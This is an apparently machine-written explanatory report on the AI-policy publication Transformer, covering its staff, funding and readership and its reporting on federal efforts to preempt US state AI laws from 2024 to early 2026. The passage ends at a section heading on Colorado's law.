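# Transformer's reporting on US federal AI policy and the preemption of state AI laws

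## What Transformer is, how it covers Washington and who reads it

Transformer is an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence. Shakeel Hashim, formerly a news editor at The Economist, started it in May 2024 and edits it from London. Its email briefing, Transformer Weekly, covers the White House, Congress, the states and the AI companies. Its stated mission is to help decision makers "anticipate and steer the impacts of transformative AI", meaning AI tools powerful enough to radically reshape society.

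Transformer's Washington coverage matters because it has closely followed a dispute in US AI policy since 2025 over whether states may keep regulating AI or whether Congress and the president should stop them. Transformer says its readers include senior officials.

Congress and state legislatures can both pass laws on the same subject. Where those laws conflict, federal law overrides state law. This is called preemption. The moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress, was one form of it. The proposal would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and a short-lived compromise cut this to five. An executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies, is weaker because it does not itself change any statute and a successor can revoke it. When a draft order against state AI laws circulated in November 2025, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil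 society group, said, "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*).

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and some state laws, such as California's SB 53, apply specifically to it. The effect of a preemption bill can depend heavily on how it treats such laws. Drafters often exempt "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not target AI specifically, but the legal research group LawAI found very little agreement among experts on what the phrase covers (*AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*). A legislator can therefore read a preemption bill carefully and still not know which state laws would survive it, which leaves specialist publications with plenty to explain.

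### From one writer to a newsroom

Transformer began inside its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and funds reporters. Hashim was a Tarbell journalist in residence in 2024, and according to the Tarbell Center (2025), the residency became a permanent job growing Transformer. Hashim's is the only byline on the early weekly issues listed by Transformer. Their subtitles were often just lists of topics, such as one from December 2024 that runs from the AI views of David Sacks, a Trump adviser, to Elon Musk's computing cluster.

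Transformer relaunched in September 2025. Hashim wrote in the publication that it would no longer be a "(mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter". Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, a neuroscientist by training who had written for Vox and Wired, became the San Francisco Bay Area reporter, and Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for opinion pieces by outside writers. Subscribers would get two or three emails a week, with more articles on the website.

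None of these four people lived in Washington. To change that, Hashim advertised late in 2025 for a senior reporter, preferably in the Washington area, on up to $120,000 a year (Transformer, *We're hiring a policy reporter*). The job was to find sources in the capital and in key states, break news on bills, lobbying and executive actions, and write the briefing's lead analysis in weeks with big policy news. Veronica Irwin's byline appears in Transformer's listings from 27 February 2026. A week later Irwin and Ford wrote the briefing without Hashim, and on 4 September Irwin wrote it alone. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) led with legislators' inaction during a run of AI safety incidents.

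Transformer called itself a four-person newsroom in April 2026 and was advertising its first non-editorial post, a head of audience. Hashim, Jackson, Ford and Irwin were still writing for it that autumn, and Condliffe was opinion editor. It remains very small for a publication that covers Congress, the White House, several statehouses, Brussels, London and the AI industry.

### What an issue holds

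Two issues seventeen months apart show how the briefing changed. The issue of 4 July 2025, Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, has seven sections: "The big story", "The discourse", "Policy", "Influence", "Industry", "Moves" and "Best of the rest". Hashim wrote the lead in the first person and began by admitting to a bad prediction. After the lead and a set of quotations, the issue is almost entirely news items of a sentence or two. "Policy" covers a draft Commerce Department rule on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, a planned House roundtable and a congressman's letter. "Influence" covers think tanks and advocacy groups, and "Moves" lists people changing jobs, including three new Washington hires at OpenAI. The word "reportedly" occurs 18 times, which suggests that much of the issue relayed other outlets' work.

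*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the issue of 4 December 2026, opens instead with "Need to know", three bullet points for readers with half a minute. The big story follows, then a second analysis under "Also notable", then a list of Transformer's own articles from that week. "The discourse", which came second in 2025, now comes fifth. Hashim signs both analyses. These changes go back to the relaunch. *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, from September 2025, already has signed items and a list of Transformer's own articles.

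The analysis takes sides, so signing it helps readers separate it from the roundup. In the December issue, Hashim ranked three federal bills by strength and welcomed all of them. In September 2026, Hashim called President Trump's position on AI terrible policy and terrible politics in the lead of *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim had made the policy case in The Guardian the same week. A congressional aide who wants a neutral summary will find the short items closer to one.

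Exclusives are a smaller but growing share of the output. They include a commissioned poll on the 2028 election and a campaign finance tracker that pulls new filings from the Federal Election Commission every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Transformer also used commission filings for *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, which reported the apparent demise of a political committee linked to a pro-Trump group, Innovation Council Action. The group's spokesperson dismissed it as a "lame story" that someone had failed to sell to more reputable outlets. Transformer published the comment and replied that nobody had tipped it off and that it had looked at the commission's website out of curiosity.

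Transformer has had a separate section for outside opinion since its relaunch. The December 2026 series on the next presidential election includes articles by two members of the House, Republican Nathaniel Moran and Democrat Lori Trahan, each advising their own party on AI. Trahan also sponsors one of the three bills that Hashim ranked that week. Hashim judged it the least prescriptive of the three, so writing for Transformer does not appear to have earned her a more favorable review.

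For people who work in Congress, the most useful part is probably the comparison of bills, which shows who tests the models, who can block a release and whether stronger state laws survive. The briefing also gives the dates of upcoming hearings. Executive branch officials get news of draft rules, agency deadlines and what Congress plans to ask them.

### Who reads it

Nearly all public information about Transformer's readership comes from Transformer or the Tarbell Center, usually in texts meant to attract staff or donations. While raising money in September 2025, Tarbell said Transformer had more than 6,000 subscribers and aimed for more than 40,000. In its advertisement for a policy reporter, Transformer said its subscribers included "senior officials in the US and UK governments" and leaders at every major AI company. By April 2026 it had over 11,000 subscribers, "with a particular expansion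 in DC", and wanted more than 20,000 by the end of the year.

On those figures, the list grew by roughly 740 people a month between September and April. Reaching 20,000 by the end of December would take about 1,000 a month. The April number appears to be the latest Transformer has published, so it is unclear whether growth sped up enough.

The figures also show little about who reads Transformer. A subscriber is an address on a mailing list, and some addresses probably came from the paid LinkedIn campaigns that Transformer was running at the time. The number of subscribers who open the emails is not public. "DC" includes lobbyists, think tanks, company policy teams and journalists as well as congressional staff, and Transformer has not given a number for any of these groups. It is also unclear how many people "senior officials" refers to.

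There is less evidence from outside sources. When the draft order on state AI laws circulated in November 2025, Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, cited Hashim for the observation that one of the order's ideas resembled a policy paper from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer lists citations in The New York Times, Politico, Axios and several other outlets, and the Tarbell Center adds the Financial Times and Semafor, though both lists are self-reported. Such citations mean that Transformer's reporting can reach officials who have never subscribed. In a comment on Tarbell's appeal for donations, Charbel-Raphael Segerie called the newsletter "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community". This presumably refers to the AI safety community, whose praise is little evidence of Transformer's standing on Capitol Hill.

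The articles by Moran and Trahan are better evidence of Transformer's standing in Congress. Politicians place op-eds where they expect useful people to see them, and one from each party chose Transformer in the same week. That doesn't show whether they or their staff read it regularly.

No one appears to have documented a Transformer article leading to a changed policy decision. The evidence would need to resemble the events Hashim described in Transformer in July 2025. LawAI produced an analysis of the compromise moratorium text on a Sunday night, advocacy groups pushed it to Senate leaders on Monday, and a key senator changed sides late that day. Even in that case, the analysis was only one of several pressures.

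### Views, money and critics

Transformer's editors declare a position on AI in *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025). They see a "non-negligible" chance that society is close to transformative AI, and they think such technology could pose risks to society as a whole. They do not claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen. Beyond that, they promise a range of opinion and note that staff disagree with one another. The position also affects hiring, as the advertisement for the policy reporter listed sympathy with Transformer's "core mission and views" among the qualities of a good candidate.

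Hashim was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a philanthropic movement whose members often believe that badly managed AI could be catastrophic. He edits Transformer and also sits on the leadership team of its publisher, Tarbell.

Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, originally used it to give away their fortune. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $23.1 million in grants from Coefficient Giving to Tarbell, or 89% of the recorded total. That money pays for Tarbell's fellowships and grants as well as Transformer. Tarbell has since become a sizeable funder of other newsrooms. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported that it aims to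 give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement.

The same funder has backed one side of the preemption fight. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* records a grant of $3 million over two years to that advocacy group, known as ARI. In July 2025 Hashim named ARI, LawAI and the youth-founded group Encode among those whose campaigning helped defeat the moratorium. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, which is active on state AI laws, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

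In its ethics guide, Transformer promises disclosure when a story is about a funder or includes an interview with someone who works for one. That wording doesn't cover a campaign group that only shares a funder with Transformer, and the July 2025 issue credits ARI without a note about funding. A Senate aide weighing that credit would probably have wanted such a note.

Published criticism of the money has so far focused on Tarbell's fellowships, which place reporters in other newsrooms at Tarbell's expense. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about a Tarbell fellow's story on its legal threats against nonprofits. One of the nonprofits was a Tarbell donor, and NBC added a disclosure. Tani thought the fellows had done legitimate work but that editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by an outside group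 with a point of view. The Washington Examiner, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among the most common topics. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told both outlets that fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy. The blogger Stephen Downes was unpersuaded, arguing that Tarbell has already exercised influence by choosing whom to fund.

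Downes's point applies more strongly to Transformer than to the fellowships. A fellow at Bloomberg answers to Bloomberg's editors, whereas Transformer has no host newsroom between it and Tarbell. It relies instead on written commitments that funders do not choose stories or see them before publication, and that Tarbell's views are not Transformer's. It takes no advertising or sponsorship, bars staff from owning shares in the companies they cover, and contacts the people it criticises before publishing. Reporters must disclose financial and romantic conflicts but not friendships, which is a real limit in a field this small. The guide is still dated 8 September 2025, but it lists Irwin, whose job Transformer had not yet advertised then, so someone has revised it since without changing the date.

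Transformer's conduct is better evidence of its independence than a policy document, and some of it counts in Transformer's favour. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, a political group on the safety side, for concealing donors, and noted that the group lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. The article also drew on an interview with the group's largest disclosed individual donor, who had given $500,000. A publication that simply served its funder's allies would have had little reason to run it. However, the article criticised how those allies behave and did not challenge the view of AI risk they share with Transformer.

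## May 2024 to July 2025: from Biden's order to the defeat of the first moratorium

When Transformer started in May 2024, federal AI policy rested largely on an executive order President Biden had signed seven months earlier. According to the Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory* (2024), the order required companies to report to the government on how they trained AI models and kept them secure, including data from vulnerability tests. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to work on safety standards and methods for testing models. Congress had not written any of this into law.

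Transformer covered the order's last months mostly in one-line items. The 4 October 2024 issue has a line on White House guidance for agencies buying AI tools and another on the US AI Safety Institute seeking comments about chemical and biological risks. Transformer gave Congress a little more space. In the 20 September issue, Hashim quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, telling a Senate hearing that scientists at the AI companies treat human-level AI as "an entirely serious goal". He also quoted Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who expected Congress to regulate AI through a few bills a year for ten years. Eight months later, Obernolte was defending a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws.

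### The veto of SB 1047

Hashim paid more attention that autumn to SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest and most expensive AI models. OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign it, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI because state laws would create a confusing patchwork (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill.

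Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated reason, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, was that the bill covered only the biggest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. Hashim wrote that this "makes no sense" and was clearly not the real reason. He blamed Silicon Valley's hold on the Democratic Party in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, noting that Google was a major donor to several Californian members of Congress and that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist.

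That evidence is circumstantial. Newsom signed other AI bills in the same session, including one that makes developers disclose the sources of their training data. Those signatures are hard to explain if he was simply doing what the industry wanted. Hashim did print the other side's reactions, including the policy writer Dean Ball's view that the bill was too sweeping.

Hashim also called federal legislation a "pipe dream" and SB 1047 the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term. He was right about Congress, which passed no such law in the period covered here. His claim about SB 1047 held for a year, until Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, as Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* reported.

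### Trump's return and the end of Biden's order

On 6 November 2024, the day after the presidential election, Transformer published Hashim's analysis of what Donald Trump's victory meant for AI safety. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order on his first day, and the Republican platform called the order dangerous. Hashim added that Trump would probably replace it, because an allied think tank had already drafted a new one.

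Hashim was much less sure about the direction of policy, because Trump's advisers disagreed. JD Vance, the incoming vice-president, suspected that calls for AI regulation were a way for big companies to protect themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen backed Trump because of his stance on AI. But Elon Musk put the chance of AI going badly at 10% to 20%, wanted a regulator and had supported SB 1047.

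Transformer's issue of 8 November repeated the forecast. Citing Politico, Hashim reported that the framework for AI legislation drawn up by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was "likely dead". The most consequential item in the issue turned out to be the news that Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, a critic of AI regulation, was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Hashim also corrected his earlier statement that the AI Safety Institute was based on Biden's order, after readers pointed out that the order never mentions the institute.

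Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed a new one three days later. Transformer's *Unravelling the Stargate spin* fairly called the replacement a "placeholder". The new order gave three officials six months to write an AI action plan and required a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Adams (2025), in *Trump’s AI Executive Order and What it Means*, describes the new order's aims as removing barriers to innovation and strengthening American leadership.

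Both halves of Hashim's forecast came true, although Trump had announced the first himself. The split among the advisers mattered less than Hashim had suggested. Musk was not among the officials writing the plan, and in January Hashim was already criticising him for failing to use his influence on AI safety. The Safety Institute survived the repeal, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept much of its work, including tests for national security risks.

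### A ban inside a budget bill

With Biden's order gone, the states were the main source of new AI rules. Transformer reported in November 2024 that they had considered 693 AI bills that year and enacted 113. On 11 May 2025 Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the wording published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the committee advanced the text on 14 May after an amendment to remove the moratorium failed.

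Guthrie put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, which deals with taxes and spending, because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd rule strips reconciliation bills of provisions that do not really concern the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's procedural adviser, judges which provisions fail. Inside Global Tech (2025) explained that the parliamentarian could treat any budgetary effect of the moratorium as incidental, because a ban on state rules has little direct effect on federal money. Obernolte answered that the ban would safeguard $500 million in the bill for modernising federal computer systems with AI.

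Transformer first reported the moratorium on 16 May in *The flywheels are spinning*, as the second story after one about a Google DeepMind coding system. Hashim thought the provision was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule and noted that Cruz had admitted this. He also warned that the issue would not go away, because Cruz planned to include a similar provision in his own bill.

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Transformer had announced a week off, so it sent no briefing the next day. Its 30 May issue, *AI unemployment discourse is heating up*, gave the bill's passage one line. The issue also reported an early objection from Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who said Congress should not stop the states from regulating AI before passing a federal law of its own. It cited a poll in which 78% of Republicans agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on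 the sidelines for a full decade", though that wording probably led the poll to overstate opposition to the moratorium.

### The argument about a patchwork

Guthrie argued that companies sell AI across the country and cannot sensibly follow different rules in every state. The Markup (2025) cited a count of nearly 600 AI bills that legislators in 45 states had considered by mid-May. Differing state rules would burden a small firm more than Google, since compliance lawyers cost much the same whatever the size of the company. A single large state can also set rules for everyone, because few developers would build a separate model for California. The idea had some support outside the Republican Party, including from Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis.

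The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that "over 1,000 AI-related laws" threatened American competitiveness against China. Most of those were only proposals. The researcher Steven Adler reviewed them, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, published the results in *AI #123*. About 40% of the bills did not really concern AI. Of those that did, around 90% imposed no specific requirements on developers. Adler doubted that more than 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier AI, and most of those would never become law.

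Adler's numbers weaken the case for protecting frontier developers, but they are less relevant to employers that screen applicants with software or lenders that score them. These businesses can face real differences between states, and the moratorium also covered automated decision systems. Blackburn's better objection was that preemption normally replaces state rules with a federal rule, while this proposal would have blocked state rules for up to ten years without providing a federal one.

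Readers of Transformer would have struggled to weigh any of this. The seven weekly issues from 16 May to 4 July name many of the moratorium's supporters and describe their lobbying at some length, but none explains the patchwork argument. That was a serious gap for a congressional aide preparing a member to debate the provision.

### Broadband money

In early June Cruz's committee rewrote the moratorium to get it past the Byrd rule. States would now have to comply if they wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections. Transformer's 6 June issue, *The moratorium fight continues*, led with the change. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Hashim that the new money was a "fig leaf" and that he expected the parliamentarian to reject the provision, though he was less confident than about the House version. Hashim also reported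 Sen. Ed Markey's discovery that the revised bill still contained the original ban as well as the new condition.

Opposition was spreading among Republicans. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to taking power from the states and said she was not "voting for the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the Terminator films. A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the idea. Hashim wondered whether legislators might regret proposing it.

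A week later, he reported in Transformer's *Can Alexandr Wang save Meta?* that Republicans no longer had a Senate majority for the provision. His list of opponents included Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who had no vote. It also included Josh Hawley, Blackburn, Ron Johnson and Rick Scott, and four Republican defections were just enough to defeat the provision if every Democrat joined them. The next issue, *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, added little on the moratorium beyond more lobbying by large technology companies. Its lead story was about a New York frontier AI bill that the moratorium could have blocked.

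On 22 June the parliamentarian found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, so Weil's prediction was wrong. The doubt Hashim expressed on 16 May holds up better, because it was about the House version, which senators had rewritten to avoid this problem.

Then the parliamentarian reopened the question, apparently over how much money a state would lose. BEAD had about $42.5 billion, and the bill added $500 million. Cruz said only the new money was at stake. Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of LawAI disagreed, concluding in a 26 June 2025 memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, that a court would most likely apply the text to the whole fund.

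Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published on 27 June, said California and New York might decide to keep regulating if defiance cost them only a share of $500 million. But Arnold and Bullock thought the wording would probably also let companies sue to block state AI laws, so a state that took the money could face lawsuits as well as lose its grant.

In the same issue, Hashim thought an amendment to remove the moratorium could pass, naming six Republican senators who had expressed dissatisfaction and two who were uncertain. He also thought the bill could struggle when it returned to the House, where it had passed by one vote and Greene now opposed it. This was the best analysis Transformer published during the fight, because readers could check the forecast against the names.

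### The China committee's hearing

Hashim put the moratorium second that week, after a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Members there discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said that AI from either country "should not be released until we know it's safe" and announced a bill to require that AGI follow human values. Rep. Jill Tokuda, also a Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or the US could lose control of a system that then acted on its own. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

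Hashim called this a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier, though he admitted this might be wishful thinking. The committee's next step suggests he was slightly too optimistic. Its leaders wrote to the Commerce Secretary with recommendations on securing chips, data centres and AI models against China. They warned that China might share advanced AI with terrorists but, as thezvi pointed out, left out the hearing's discussion of losing control over AI. Members can ask questions at a hearing without committing to anything, so their questions are weak evidence of how they will vote.

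### Blackburn's deal and its collapse

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise, a five-year moratorium that would spare state laws on child online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn cared about the second exemption because of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from imitation. Transformer, citing Politico, reported that she also hoped the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee.

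At 9:55 that evening LawAI published an analysis by Arnold and Bullock (2025), *The AI Moratorium*, which argued that a condition attached to the exemptions made them ineffective. The text listed several kinds of exempt law, ending with common law, followed by a comma and a requirement not to place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If that requirement limited only common law, Blackburn's laws would be exempt. Arnold and Bullock thought the comma made it apply to the whole list. They added that common law is general by nature, so it would rarely burden AI disproportionately and hardly needed the limit. The ELVIS Act, which falls almost entirely on AI companies, would probably fail the test. They accepted that other readings were possible but expected companies to sue over the question either way.

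R Street disagreed, predicting that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name. States may well have done so, but that doesn't address the point about the comma. A senator who had made the deal to protect particular laws had good reason to withdraw if there was even a fair chance of losing them in court.

Advocates and unions took up the criticism on Monday. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, presumably written by its Democrats, since Cruz was chairman, quotes LawAI's analysis at length. According to Transformer, the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis were also reportedly calling Blackburn's office. By the end of the day, Blackburn had abandoned the deal. She told Axios (2025) that the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and she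 joined Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove it. Cruz then backed the removal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Thezvi thought that once a majority supported removal, Republican leaders had their members switch together to hide the split. The provision had come close to passing two days earlier.

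### Hashim's mistake and his reading of the result

On the Monday, after the deal but before it collapsed, Hashim wrote on Twitter that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". The movement won the fight over the moratorium less than a day later.

His own reporting should have made him more careful. On 27 June he had listed six dissatisfied Republicans. Five were left after Blackburn made her deal, and removing the moratorium required four. The deal might have won over some of those five, but nothing he had published showed that it had.

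In the 4 July issue Hashim conceded the point but argued that the result was more a victory for "anti-tech groups" than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium as long as it exempted laws protecting children and artists, and many of the groups fighting it cared mainly about present-day harms like those. He bet that a moratorium limited to laws aimed at extreme risks, like SB 1047, would have passed.

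This argument has considerable merit. A narrower ban would have given child-safety campaigners and musicians much less reason to oppose it. It would also have affected few existing state laws, so fewer state politicians would have had laws to defend. Newsom's veto had already shown that a bill on extreme risks could fail even in a state run by Democrats and despite strong support in the polls.

But Hashim examined only Blackburn's motives, and his bet depends on those of the other Republicans. Some opponents objected to Congress overriding the states at all, which a narrow ban would also have done. Greene's complaint combined states' rights with fear of AI getting out of control. Hawley had been working with Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, on a framework for regulating AI since before the moratorium was proposed, so he might well have opposed a narrow version too. "Anti-tech" is also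 a poor description of Republican governors and state legislators who wanted to keep their own powers. Hashim was probably right that safety groups needed stronger allies to win, but the odds that his bet was right are closer to even.

The 6 June suggestion that lawmakers might regret the proposal has proved only partly right. Adam Thierer, an R Street analyst who supported the moratorium, complained that week of a populist movement "hell-bent on destroying" the technology industry, and the writer Jason Hausenloy thought the proposal had provoked that movement. In May 2026 Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that resistance to federal rules had left room for stricter state ones, such as a bill in Illinois requiring outside audits of AI companies. The sponsors, however, showed no sign of regret. Cruz indicated that he would look for another way to override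 state AI laws, and Guthrie then said the same within days of the vote.

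## July 2025 to May 2026: the defence bill, Trump's order and offers of a deal

Within a month of the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, the Trump administration made a milder attempt to limit state AI laws. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, told agencies to keep AI-related federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. It accepted that states could pass "prudent" ones, but didn't define either word.

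Technology companies wanted more than that. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported in August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to act, after five states had passed significant AI laws. At the end of September, Newsom signed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

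### The defence bill

On 17 November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told the news outlet Punchbowl that he might attach preemption to the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for six decades, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. Members who object to an attachment must get it removed or vote against the whole bill. The Byrd rule's budget test doesn't apply to the NDAA, but the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

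Trump endorsed the idea in a post the next day. He had made no direct public statement about the summer's moratorium, and IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* suggested that his open support might lead earlier opponents to back the idea. Hours before the post, he had reportedly met Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. The group is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

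Hashim still thought preemption's odds were poor. In Transformer's 21 November issue, *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*, he pointed out that it was opposed by Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as well as Senate Democrats and the Republican governors of Florida, Utah and Arkansas. He also acknowledged that Trump's support and the threat of super PAC money had improved its chances. This forecast was sounder than his pessimistic one in June because he started from who had to vote for the bill.

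On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, although he was still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The House passed the bill the following week with only minor AI provisions.

On 3 December, Hashim argued in Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* that Scalise and Cruz had twice opened by proposing preemption without a meaningful federal standard, and had twice united opponents who agreed on little else, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. He expected the industry to concede far more next time, and cited as an early sign Leamer's endorsement of a framework that would have looked too expansive six months before. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, an announcement by the advocacy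 group ARI, MacKenzie likewise credited a coalition of parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers.

The point about Congress has held up well, since later offers included some federal rules. Hashim was less convincing on Trump. He thought Trump looked weak and would "doubtless be wary" of advice from Leamer and his allies. Trump may have been wary of them, but he still signed an executive order against state AI laws eight days later.

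### The draft order

A draft of that order had been public for three weeks. Transformer published it on 19 November, saying it was the first to release the full text and acknowledging that The Information, Reuters and Semafor had reported on the draft earlier. *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also dates the text's public circulation to 19 November, which is consistent with Transformer's claim but doesn't establish who released it first.

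The draft would have created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. One suggested argument relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. It bars states from burdening that trade excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. A developer in Texas that had to change its model to satisfy California might argue that California was in effect regulating business in Texas.

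Transformer pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had proposed much the same argument in September. This is only modest evidence of influence, because the dormant Commerce Clause is a standard basis for attacking state laws. The draft also blamed the state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to the transcript in *Rumored Trump EO*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That wording is a closer match to a statement by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who had accused Anthropic a month earlier of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The draft gave Sacks a consulting role in nearly every step.

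The order also put states' federal funding at risk. The Commerce Department would list state laws that conflicted with Trump's policy, and states with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in June. Agencies would also consider attaching conditions to other grants, so that a state with a conflicting law could get the money by agreeing not to enforce it. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law requiring changes to an AI model's truthful output conflicted with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

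Publishing the full text was valuable because a state attorney general's staff could start preparing a defence from the actual clauses, which they could not have done from a summary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also used the document to threaten Congress during the NDAA negotiations, until House Republican leaders asked the White House to hold off. Transformer's accompanying article was brief and did little to explain how much of the plan would survive in court. Two days later Hashim called the order "legally shaky" without saying why.

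### What Trump signed

Trump signed the order on 11 December. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps nearly all of the draft's mechanisms. The draft attacked two states' laws, California's SB 53 (described but not named) and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The signed order names only Colorado's and omits the draft's line about regulatory capture.

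Other changes that appear to limit the administration may not restrain it much. The task force may challenge only laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and Commerce must list "onerous" laws, but the administration decides which laws fit those descriptions. California also remained exposed, because the order still requires Commerce to identify laws that may force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

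The most important addition to the order is an exemption for child safety laws, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI. It is easy to misread because it applies only to the legislative proposal that Trump's advisers were to write for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law. Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*, the issue of 12 December, described the exemption correctly and noted that the criticism of SB 53 had disappeared.

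The order changed little by itself, beyond directing federal lawyers and, within limits set by Congress, federal money. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies to keep complying with state laws already in effect, because these stay enforceable unless a court blocks them. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member behind the state's RAISE Act, told Connecticut Public (2025) that nothing had previously stopped the attorney general from suing. That is true, but a team whose only job is to bring such lawsuits makes them more likely.

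Hashim thought the order was meant to scare states, that states like California and New York would probably ignore it, and that the litigation would leave companies less certain about the rules. He called it "possibly unconstitutional" without explaining why, and a reader asked in the comments what he meant. He should also have given more support for his claim that the AI industry had not asked for the order and did not want it, since he had recently traced one of the order's main arguments to Andreessen Horowitz. The firm may well have preferred a statute, but Hashim offered no evidence that it disliked the order.

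Democratic Sen. Ed Markey drafted a bill to block Trump's order and wanted a vote on it as part of a government funding bill, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025).

### Colorado's law in court

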